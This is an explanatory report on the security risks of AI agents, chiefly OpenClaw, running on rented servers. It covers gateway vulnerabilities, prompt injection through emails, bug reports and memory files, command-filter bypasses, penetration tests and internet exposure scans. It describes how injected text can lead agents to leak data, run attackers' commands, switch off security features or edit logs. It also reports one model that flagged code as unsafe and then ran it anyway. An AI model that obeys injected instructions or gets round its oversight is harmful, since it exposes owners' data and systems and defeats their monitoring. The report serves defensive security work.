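# Security risks of giving AI agents their own virtual private server

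## How an AI agent runs on a rented server

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model outputs a request for an action, and the software carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the job is done. People who want an agent to run all day often put it on a virtual private server (VPS), a virtual machine rented from a hosting company. A VPS is always on, reachable over the internet and usually under the renter's full control. The agent can run commands, use the passwords and keys its owner has given it, keep notes from one day to the next, and start tasks on a schedule while the owner is asleep. Each of these abilities carries a security risk. Strangers can try to steer the agent with text, and the agent can also break something on its own. In either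 case the owner may find out late, and when several agents share a machine, it becomes hard to tell which of them did what.

Much of the public evidence concerns a single program, OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), it had 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within four days of its final renaming in late January 2026, and more than 360,000 by late April. People with no programming knowledge could install it and talk to it through WhatsApp or Telegram. Li and colleagues argue that the choices that made it easy to use also caused its worst weaknesses, above all the choice to run a single background program with access to the whole system.

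### The server and its keys

A hosting company runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. Each has its own operating system (usually Linux), its own disk and, in most cases, its own public internet address.

Root is the administrator account on Linux. A program running as root can read every file on the machine, install software, change the firewall and rewrite the logs. Many owners give an agent an ordinary account plus `sudo`, a command that runs other commands as root. If `sudo` requires no password, the agent can do anything root can.

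SSH is the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. The server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, and anyone with a matching private key can log in from anywhere that can reach the SSH port. An agent that can edit this list can let someone else in by adding their public key, and that person keeps access until someone notices the key and removes it. Private keys stored on the server can also give access to other machines, such as the code host where a coding agent sends its work.

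The hosting company's control API lets programs do what a customer can do through the dashboard. A program with an API token can create new servers at the renter's expense, copy a disk, or delete a server. At many companies, it can also reset the root password. Firewall rules and file permissions inside the server can't prevent this, because the requests go to the hosting company rather than the server. Some companies issue tokens with narrower permissions, which are worth checking for because an agent that needs to enlarge a disk may otherwise also be able to erase it.

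### Why agents leave the laptop

People usually run agents on a rented server because laptops go to sleep. In ma.ttias.be's *Setting up a remote environment for agentic coding*, a developer describes keeping a Mac awake with the lid open because closing it ended any coding session in progress. On a server, the work continues when the developer loses their connection, and they can pick up the same session from a phone. The developer first used a small VPS with two virtual processors, but several agents running test suites at once overloaded it, so they moved to a rented physical machine for €137 a month. A rented physical machine has much the same security risks as a VPS.

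In this careful setup, only the SSH port is open to the public internet, as an emergency entrance, and everything else is on a private network between the developer's own devices. The developer removed automatic updates, because an update that rebooted the server overnight would kill every running agent, and now installs patches by hand. The firewall blocks incoming traffic by default but allows all outgoing traffic. The published firewall settings include no egress control, which limits the outside addresses a server or process may contact. This is normal for a development machine, but it means that a program on the server can send data anywhere.

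Safety can also be a reason to move an agent to a rented server. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in their two-week live test its own virtual machine at a cloud company. When OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. On a remote machine, the owner can grant access to one service at a time, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it.

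Moving an agent to a rented server removes some targets and adds others. Tax returns and saved browser passwords stay on the owner's computer, but the agent gets a public address that anyone can probe, and it runs unwatched for long hours. The hosting account also becomes a target, because anyone who takes it over controls the server, however well the owner configured it. Personal data is protected only as long as the owner doesn't give the agent access to it. An agent that answers email, for example, needs the mailbox, which is where most other accounts send their password-reset links.

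### The path of one message

Suppose the owner asks over Telegram whether the server's disk is filling up. The message arrives at the gateway, the long-running program that receives messages, starts the agent's turns and passes its tool calls to the server. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway as routing messages from all the connected channels and controlling who and what may connect. The gateway also picks the session. A persistent session is the agent's conversation and working state, which the gateway keeps on disk and resumes across days and restarts, so the question about the disk is added to whatever the agent was doing yesterday.

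OpenClaw then assembles the context and sends it to the model. The context is all the text the model will see on this turn: general instructions, a description of the available tools, the earlier conversation, several text files from the agent's own folder, and finally the question. In most setups the model runs on the computers of a company such as Anthropic, so the server has to store a key for that service, and everything in the context leaves the server.

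The model cannot run commands on the server directly. It returns a tool call, a structured request to run a command such as `df -h`, which shows disk space. OpenClaw runs the command in a shell, with the permissions of the Linux account it runs under, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The model may then request a second command to find the largest folder. Once it answers in prose, the gateway sends the answer to Telegram and saves the exchange. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same sequence, from intake to storage, and adds that each session handles one run at a time. No human approves the commands unless the owner has changed the settings. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes running without approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

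The saved exchange is an agent trace, a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning. A host log is a record that the operating system or network makes, independent of what the agent says it did. The two would match for a single disk query, but they differ when the agent starts a script that starts ten other programs. The trace then has one line, while the host log has all eleven events if that kind of logging is turned on. A monitoring gap is an action, or a connection between actions, that no log records, that no one reviews, or that someone reviews too late. An agent with root access can easily create such gaps by editing the logs on its own machine, so copies kept elsewhere are more reliable.

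### Files the agent reads and rewrites

Much of the agent's configuration is in the files in its folder. In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues document the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose files include `AGENTS.md` for operating instructions, `SOUL.md` for persona and boundaries, `USER.md` for facts about the owner and `MEMORY.md` for long-term notes. OpenClaw copies these files into the context on every turn and by default cuts each one off at 20,000 characters. However, it loads `MEMORY.md` only in private sessions, which keeps personal notes out of group chats.

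Despite its name, `TOOLS.md` only holds notes about tools and does not control which ones the agent can use. The other files in the list also guide the model without restricting what it can do. A line in `SOUL.md` that forbids sending documents to strangers can influence the model, but if the model issues the command anyway, the shell will run it.

The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, and it remembers things only by writing to them. It keeps daily logs and searches them later. Before compressing a long conversation, OpenClaw gives the agent a silent extra turn to save important facts. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a public page from the team behind the live test, emphasizes that the files are ordinary text and that edits take effect without a build or release step.

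Any stored text that an agent later reads back into its context, such as a memory file or checklist, can mislead it repeatedly. A misleading sentence in a chat message loses influence as the conversation continues, but the agent rereads the same sentence in `AGENTS.md` every turn, alongside the owner's real instructions and with nothing to show where it came from. Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities, are also designed to be read into its context, and strangers write many of them.

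### Waking without a message

A heartbeat wakes the agent automatically at regular intervals to read a checklist and decide whether to act. According to OpenClaw's current documentation page *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes (up to 48 wake-ups a day), or an hour when the owner connects to Anthropic's models with a login token. Each wake-up is a full agent turn, by default in the main session with the whole conversation attached.

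When nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code word and the gateway discards the reply. The code word was `HEARTBEAT_OK` in February and is now `NO_REPLY`. This spares the owner 48 messages a day reporting that all is well, but it also means the owner's chat looks the same whether the agent did nothing overnight or did a lot without reporting it. The web chat history hides these silent turns too, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. If a heartbeat starts background work without sending a message, the status record lists it as "skipped", and OpenClaw warns operators not to read that as an all-clear.

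Since the live test, the checklist has moved from a file in the agent's folder, `HEARTBEAT.md`, to a "monitor scratch" in the gateway's database. During a heartbeat, the agent can replace the entire checklist, and so write instructions for its own future wake-ups. An owner who watches the folder for changes would miss such an edit. The list of scheduled jobs does not show the text either, so the owner has to print it with a separate command.

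A cron job is a task that the server or gateway starts automatically at set times. OpenClaw now prefers the term "automations". According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs inside the gateway and stores jobs in a database, so they survive restarts and can outlast the conversation that led to them. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* also describes jobs that run a shell command directly on the server without involving the model. The approval rules for the agent's own commands do not cover these jobs, but creating one requires administrator rights over the gateway.

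For jobs that do start the agent in a fresh session, OpenClaw sets what it calls an unattended run contract. This tells the agent that no one is present to clarify or approve, and that its final reply must be the finished product instead of a question. That suits a morning news summary, but in a job that deletes old backups, it removes the chance for an unsure agent to ask before deleting them.

In OpenClaw, a job that an agent creates cannot use more tools than the agent had when it created the job. OpenClaw also instructs the agent to restate a proposed schedule in plain words and wait for the owner to confirm it, but describes this instruction as guidance to the model and says that tool policy and approvals are the enforced controls. If the owner answers one approval request with "Always allow", later runs of that job go through without another prompt.

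Besides the clock, OpenClaw's *Automations* lists web requests from other services and notices of new Gmail messages as ways to start the agent. With the Gmail option switched on, a stranger's email can start a turn while the owner is asleep.

Other agent programs have features like OpenClaw's. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, puts recurring prompts into a running conversation, according to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. *Cron Internals* explains that the gateway runs the schedule, while the model has a tool for managing jobs. Hermes Agent also has a silence code. When the model replies with it, the program stores the reply in the transcript and sends nothing to the chat, according to *Messaging Gateway*. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code offers cloud tasks that run while the user's computer is off, according to *Desktop scheduled tasks*. Findings about OpenClaw that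 depend on scheduling, stored text or silent replies should therefore apply reasonably well to other programs, but findings about one default setting or one bug need to be checked for each program.

### Prompt injection and the dangerous combination

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it in order to make the agent follow its author's instructions. It works because the owner's request, the memory files, a web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as text in one context, and no label in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, and models refuse many attempts, but there is no guarantee that they will refuse every one. According to OpenClaw, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," and its advice is to assume that the model can be manipulated.

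An attacker can target the bot without messaging it. Jin and colleagues list several routes of attack, including web pages, documents, emails, malicious skills, devices that pose as the owner's, and other users of a shared agent.

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can read and do. Li and colleagues use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. For example, an agent that sorts a company's mail might receive a message that tells it, in white text on a white background, to collect the latest invoices and forward them to a given address. The attack fails if the agent can't access invoices, can't send anything out, or reads only what its owner writes. If the agent has all three capabilities, the sender can use the owner's permissions without guessing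 a password, which is why Li and colleagues class this as a bypass of authorization.

The phrase describes theft better than sabotage. Untrusted text can trick an agent with a shell into deleting a database without sending any data out, so egress control does little to prevent it. Some outbound channels are also easy to overlook. An agent can send data out by email, but also through a web search, a code upload or a comment on a public bug report.

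### A server with three agents

The examples that follow use an invented small company that rents one VPS and runs one gateway on it with three agents, all under the same Linux user account. The first agent handles email, the second writes code, and the third maintains the server. They pass files through a shared folder. A chat channel connects them to two colleagues and to the owner, the person with administrative authority over the agents. Anyone else who can message the agents, including the two colleagues, is a non-owner. A settings file holds the API keys for the model, the mailbox, the code host and the hosting company. All three agents have a shell, and the account can use `sudo` because the third agent needs it.

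| Agent | Whose text it reads, besides the chat channel and shared folder | What its job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the company's address | The mailbox and permission to send |
| Coding | Authors of bug reports, code libraries and web documentation | The code, a key for the code host, web access |
| Upkeep | Software suppliers, and anyone who can cause a log entry | `sudo` and the hosting company's control API |

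Strangers can also reach the upkeep agent, which has the most power of the three, even though it looks the most sheltered. A failed SSH login can leave the attempted username in the server's log, so someone without an account can write a few words that the agent may read there.

The right-hand column lists what each agent's job needs, but an agent may be able to reach more, because Linux gives permissions to accounts and all three agents share one. Unless the owner restricts or sandboxes their tools, the email agent can read the coding agent's private key, run commands as root and use the hosting token. By default, agents that run outside a sandbox can also read each other's sessions and send each other messages through the gateway. OpenClaw intends one gateway for one person or for a team whose members trust each other, and warns that everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's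 authority over its tools. The owner and the two colleagues may well meet that standard, but the people who write to the company's mailbox do not.

Dividing the jobs more strictly would give only limited protection. If the owner takes the keys away from the email agent and keeps the coding agent out of the mailbox, the email agent can still save an attachment to the shared folder, and the coding agent can still open it. The email agent handles content from strangers, and the coding agent has the code and can send data off the server, so the machine as a whole combines all three dangerous conditions even if neither agent does so alone.

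The agents share the hardware too. On ma.ttias.be's original VPS, a text search by one agent used more than 5 GB of memory and brought down the whole server, twice in one day. The agents also run under the same user account. The host log records which account ran a command but not which agent, so when a file disappears, the owner has to match timestamps against three separate agent traces to learn which agent removed it.

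## What code reviews and vulnerability records show

On a server like the example company's, every message and tool call passes through the gateway, the component of OpenClaw in which researchers have found the most security flaws. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories (public notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects) against OpenClaw. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted all 470 by the component at fault and mapped each component to the stages of an attack where it could help an intruder. For a smaller set, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause of each flaw.

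The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of the month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more arrived between the start of March and mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues link the third wave to a more mature reporting process and a broader group of researchers, so the rising total doesn't show that the code was getting worse.

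| Component | February snapshot | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Chat channels (Telegram, Slack and others) | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tools (files, browser, shell) | 40 | 69 |
| Container that isolates commands | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 |
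| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The detailed analysis mostly covers the 190 advisories in the February snapshot. That figure matches neither the first wave nor the 223 advisories in the first two waves combined, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports no test of whether two people would sort the advisories the same way. The gap between the gateway and the model's context is too large for inconsistent sorting to matter, but the gap between 121 and 119 is too small to be meaningful.

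### Why a gateway flaw affects everything behind it

The gateway also keeps the list of approved commands, and anyone with its access token can do most of what the owner can. Its 121 advisories include 7 rated critical and 47 rated high, more than for any other component.

Suwansathit and colleagues show how three flaws, none rated critical, could be combined to take full control of the host. Two let a caller choose the address that OpenClaw's software would connect to, and the software sent its access token when it connected. A prompt injection could make an agent supply that address. The third let anyone with the token rewrite the list of commands that run without approval. No single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the shell, although each looked reasonable to the people who wrote that part of the program.

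The best-known gateway flaw is CVE-2026-25253 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Owners manage the gateway through a web page called the Control UI. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to that page could name a different gateway, and the page would immediately connect to it and send the stored access token. The owner only had to click a link or visit a hostile website for this to happen. The security company depthfirst found the flaw and describes the attack in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).

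Many owners bind the gateway to loopback, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so that other machines cannot reach it. An attacker with a stolen token could still get in through the owner's browser, which runs on the same machine, by using a hostile web page to make the browser open the connection. Browsers usually stop one website from interfering with another, but for WebSockets, the type of connection the gateway uses, they rely on the server to check which site a request comes from. OpenClaw's gateway did not check. The token also gave access to the gateway's settings, so once connected, the attacker could turn off approval prompts and move commands out of their container.

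The same weakness matters on a VPS because owners often reach a loopback-only gateway through an SSH tunnel, which makes the gateway appear at a local address on their laptop. While the tunnel is open, a hostile page in the laptop's browser could also reach the gateway through it.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and confirms that loopback-only installations were vulnerable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed a proof of concept but no active attacks. The developers' fix makes the page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway.

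Similar flaws have appeared since. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published in July, describes a feature that could send gateway credentials to an address chosen by the model, though only on the same machine. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, developers kept a list by hand of settings the model must not change, but the list fell behind as the program gained new settings. A manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could therefore save unsafe settings.

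### Display names, command filters and containers

Flaws in chat channels can let a non-owner pass as the owner or someone the owner has approved. OpenClaw lets owners list the people who may message an agent. Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot concerned lists that matched people by names they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass as Alice. On Telegram, if a trusted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next inherited the access.

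OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that matching by Telegram username worked, which the developers had considered a feature. The fix was to match permanent account numbers instead, and the developers then renamed the test and reversed its expected result. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way the project grew, with separate code for each of 15 platforms and no shared method for checking identity. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 still lists settings that restore name matching, but their names include the word "dangerously".

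The command rules failed because OpenClaw checked a command's text, which the shell could interpret differently. In late February, the developers fixed three bypasses in three days. One used a line break that the filter and the shell handled differently, another used a program that contains many other programs, and the third used a shortened form of a forbidden option. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that a longer list of forbidden text wouldn't solve the problem, because the filter has to determine what the shell will do.

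A container is supposed to limit the damage when such a filter fails. OpenClaw passed its container settings unchecked to Docker, the software that runs the containers. Someone who could change those settings could give a container access to Docker's controls, and through them the whole host. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as a sign that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults.

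### A single advisory about communication between agents

OpenClaw has a tool that lets one agent send messages to another agent's session. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if a user had typed them. The receiving model could not tell them apart from the owner's instructions. In the example company, a stranger who misled the email agent could have made it send orders to the upkeep agent, which has root access.

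OpenClaw now records where each message came from, adds a short label for the model and leaves such messages out when it builds long-term memory from a session. The label helps if the model takes it into account, but doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in the message.

A count of one doesn't show that communication between agents is safe. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low number to how new this kind of communication is. The count also depends on how advisories are classified. They date this advisory to February, but their February snapshot lists none for communication between agents, so they had either left it out or put it in another category. GitLab also lists a flaw that could expose one session's transcripts to another, which could reasonably count as a second case.

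The developers' rules may also have kept the count low. According to OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation, the developers close reports that treat the default messaging between agents as a vulnerability on its own. The May version didn't include that rule, so it may not have applied to the 470 advisories, but that version already excluded claims that assume hostile users on one shared gateway. A researcher who showed one agent misleading another on a default installation might well have received no advisory. The low count is therefore at least as consistent with a lack of scrutiny as with a lack of flaws.

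### What advisory counts leave out

Counts of OpenClaw vulnerabilities vary widely by source. Li and colleagues found that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs within five months of OpenClaw's rise, while security vendors reported larger totals under other counting rules. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, an undated page from a third-party tracker, lists 401 CVEs. One flaw can also produce two records. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate of the advisory for CVE-2026-25253.

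None of these totals measures how many servers attackers broke into. According to Radical Notion, 11 of the 401 CVEs have public exploit code and none are in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue depends on someone noticing an attack and reporting it, and the owner of a small VPS may not do either. A published fix also doesn't protect a server until its owner installs it.

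Advisory counts are also a poor way to compare products. OpenClaw attracted hundreds of thousands of users and many researchers within weeks, while a less popular program could have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for.

Users also describe problems that may never become advisories. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out 1,218 that might concern security, then read those by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's code repository. In these reports they identified 521 instances of weaknesses. The most common was poor access control, with 184, which broadly fits the pattern in the advisories. Exposure of sensitive data followed with 96, and injection with 87.

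Only 18 of the 521 instances concerned monitoring, such as missing logs or alerts. One user warned that without an audit log, "you won't know what happened." Another said that an agent had got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. Such a loop can happen without any flaw that an outsider could exploit. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of security advice from the comments, of which 14% concerned monitoring, auditing and defences that act while the agent runs. Only advice on limiting access (27%) and on isolation (17%) was more common.

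The coding was fairly reliable. Two people judged each item independently and agreed exactly on 96.6% of them. The filtering is harder to assess. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but with a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. Since the filter discarded roughly 24,000 posts, it could have missed around 360 reports, more than twice as many as the study kept. Owners also can't report actions they never noticed, and no filter could fix that. The 18 instances are therefore weak evidence of how common monitoring gaps are.

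### Penetration tests of two commercial systems

OpenClaw began as a weekend project, so its problems might simply reflect hurried work. In 2025, a team at IBM Research ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, on two proprietary agent products from companies with formal security reviews. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, which allow a comparison with OpenClaw.

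The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub. When a developer added a tag to a bug report, agents read the report and a copy of the code, then proposed a fix. Anyone allowed to open a bug report could use its formatting to hide instructions from the developer while still passing them to the model. The testers did this to change the assistant's proposed fixes and to run their own commands on the machine hosting it.

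That machine's command filter failed in much the same way as OpenClaw's. It blocked one option that made a file-search program run other commands, but allowed another with a similar effect. The testers then connected from the container to their own server, since nothing stopped outgoing traffic. From inside the container they could reach stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

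The second product let customers build and publish their own agents. Its tools could run any Python code on the company's servers. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote access, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let customers run code without going through the model, so the model's safety training did not protect against this. The container again had no limits on outgoing traffic, and files from earlier sessions remained in storage, where another customer could find them.

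When the testers asked the development teams which protections they had relied on, the team behind the GitHub assistant said that a developer who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." This is a weak defence when the developer can't see the instructions. The developers had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, but it didn't flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

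Investigators would have struggled to reconstruct such an attack. Eykholt and colleagues report that the systems did not always record the agents' reasoning, actions and results. Ordinary logs showed how an agent had affected its environment but not why, and security teams generally checked them only afterwards, to avoid slowing the agents down. They recommend dedicated agent logs for detecting misbehaviour and for forensic work. They note that open-source agents are often easier to trace because everything tends to run on one machine. On a VPS, this is true only as long as the agent can't alter the logs.

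Two systems are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had the first system's source code, although they think a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. The tests do establish that formal review didn't prevent the problems researchers later found in OpenClaw.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They warn that an agent running with its owner's permissions can access its own program and settings, so an injected instruction could in theory switch off its security features. If `sudo` needs no password, the agent could also change the server's passwords and give an attacker lasting control. They say this risk comes from letting the agent act as the user and that no single patch can remove it.

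### The Paperclip flaws

Paperclip is an open-source program for coordinating many agents, which its developers promote as a way to run "zero-human companies." In August 2026, the security company Oasis Security disclosed three flaws in it. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

That flaw affected Paperclip servers that required users to log in. A stranger could create an account without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful access key. Paperclip allowed only administrators to create a company, but its import feature did not apply the same check. The stranger could therefore import a company containing an agent set up to run a command of their choice. When they woke the agent, the command ran with the Paperclip server's permissions. A second flaw,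 rated 8.3, exposed agent documentation and heartbeat data because several parts of the program had no access checks.

The third flaw, rated 9.6, resembles CVE-2026-25253. In local mode, Paperclip accepted connections only from the same machine and treated each one as coming from the administrator. A hostile web page could make the developer's browser send requests to that local address, and Paperclip would carry them out. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Oasis that a malicious page could take over a locally running OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing. Both projects had treated a request's local origin as proof that the owner had made it. OpenClaw has since tightened one such rule, and local callers using one type of login now need a token to gain access, according to NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*.

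Paperclip's developers have fixed all three flaws. Mascellino mentions that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, another program for building agents, within 20 hours. Owners who install updates by hand, like the developer at ma.ttias.be, have little time to react when attackers move that quickly.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves switched off

TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released in late August 2026, has its sandbox off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, also reports that a new sandbox is off by default, and adds that the program does not encrypt the passwords and keys it stores on disk. The encryption claim is less certain because it comes only from that summary, but it fits what the Cloud Security Alliance found in an earlier version.

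As of 8 September, OpenClaw still ran commands without approval prompts by default. In February, depthfirst had described prompts for dangerous commands as the default, so owners who rely on older guides may wrongly expect a warning.

The missing encryption probably matters least of these defaults on a VPS. The gateway has to use its keys when nobody is there to enter a passphrase, so the means of decrypting them would usually have to be on the server too. Encryption would help if someone copied the disk or a backup, but it would help much less against a misled agent running commands under the gateway's account. A sandbox can keep that agent from reaching the keys.

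Version 2.0 did improve other parts of the program. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw now keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's context when it asks for them. Owners can also use the password manager 1Password, and some approvals expire if an automated job starts to behave differently.

### One trusted operator

The developers say these defaults follow from the program's purpose. OpenClaw's documentation from May describes a personal assistant with "one trusted operator" per gateway, and says no setup is perfectly secure. On this view, asking the owner to approve every command would make the assistant less useful without keeping out an attacker, because only the owner gives it commands. The documentation repeatedly advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate servers.

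This position is consistent and suits a person who runs one agent for private tasks involving only their own files. But OpenClaw now encourages wider use. By July, it had extended the definition to a team whose members trust each other. Version 2.0 then added shared sessions, which OpenClaw's developers promote in their announcement for use with "your family or team". An administrator can limit a participant to reading or making suggestions, but according to the September documentation, these roles are meant to help people collaborate and do not isolate them from one another.

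An agent with a trusted owner can also receive untrusted text. The announcement's first example is an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the important ones to Telegram. Only the parent gives the agent orders, but anyone who knows the email address can send text that the agent will read. OpenClaw's documentation advises owners to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, but the default settings leave most of that work to them. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the researcher Shea-Blymyer said that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems.

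The developers also close reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. The rule is practical because they can't patch the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. But if a stranger's email caused an agent to send out private files using only the permissions its owner had granted, the attack would not qualify for an advisory.

To follow the developers' advice, the example company would move its email agent, which reads messages from strangers, to a separate gateway with separate credentials, preferably on a second server.

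## What internet scans and registry surveys show

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. In early 2026, several security companies scanned the internet to count how many owners had opened their gateways to everyone. A scanner tries every public internet address on one or more ports, the numbered channels a machine uses to offer services, and checks whether any reply looks like OpenClaw's. The gateway uses port 18789 by default.

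The title of the web page a server returns is the easiest thing for a scan to check. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, reports 21,639 pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 instances less than a week earlier. The search did not include "OpenClaw Control", the title introduced with the program's final name a day or two earlier, so it missed servers that had already updated.

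### Reachable, unauthenticated and exploitable

A gateway is reachable if a stranger can connect to it, unauthenticated if the stranger can then get in without a password or token, and exploitable if the stranger can use a flaw to get past whatever protection it has. In most published counts, "exposed" only means reachable. Censys found that most of the gateways it could reach still required a token.

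In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz traces how owners end up with an open gateway. An owner who wants to reach their agent from anywhere picks the setup option called "LAN", which on a VPS usually exposes the gateway to the whole internet. The control page then refuses to work over an unencrypted connection, but the error message names a setting that gets around this. That setting also turns off the check that the owner has approved the connecting device. OpenClaw still requires a password or token, but in Cruz's test it accepted the single letter "a".

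Other owners put a web server on the same machine and have it pass visitors on to the gateway. The gateway then treats every visitor as local, which can let anyone in without a login. Owners could also turn off authentication altogether until the first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option. In Cruz's scans, however, the number of servers running the previous version, Moltbot, was still growing.

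Exploitability is harder to judge from outside. CVE-2026-25253, for example, needed the owner's click and affected even loopback-only gateways, which internet scans can't find. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, says that all of the roughly 17,500 instances it found are vulnerable to this flaw. But it describes the flaw as a page that gives stored API keys to anyone who requests it, which doesn't match what depthfirst and GitLab reported, and its published method only identifies the software. The count is still useful, but not as evidence of how many instances were vulnerable.

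SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 63%, citing the same company's research. The two figures may cover different flaws or different days. A scanner can often identify a gateway's version from the page the gateway returns, which shows whether a fix is missing but not whether an attacker could exploit the flaw without the owner's help.

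### Why the counts differ

The largest count came on 24 March, when Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat and read out "almost half a million" instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. The article doesn't give the search terms. A month before, Cato Networks (2026) had reported just over 45,000, using the search engine Shodan.

One week after the interview, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used a published Censys query and found 63,070 gateways. Owners are unlikely to have taken seven in eight gateways offline within a week, so Maor's search probably counted something else. The table therefore leaves out Maor's figure.

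Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports another sudden rise, with SecurityScorecard's count passing 135,000 by 12 February, well above counts published earlier the same day. The security training organisation SANS warns that outsiders often can't tell whether a spike in Shodan or Censys data is real or comes from an error in the scanning service. The same caution applies here, because real adoption is unlikely to cause such a jump within one day.

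| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of two older titles | Censys |
| 3 February (published) | 17,590 | Pages with any of three titles, on any port | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on port 18789, added up over daily scans | Cruz |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's instances, on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
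| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's later total, with no published query | Constantinescu |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Live instances on four ports | CyberDesserts |

Some of the early growth was real. Cruz's daily scans, which used the same method throughout, recorded a 177% increase between 27 and 28 January. But Cruz's total includes servers that were online for only one of the thirteen days, so it doesn't show how many were running at once.

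The choice of ports affects a scan's count about as much as the date does. Hunt.io found 47% of its instances on port 18789 and 49% on the two standard web ports, often behind another web server. Its searches by page title found 17,590 instances, while its searches by other fingerprints, limited to OpenClaw's own ports, found between 6,801 and 8,260. If the same pattern held in March, CyberDesserts' query missed about half of the reachable gateways.

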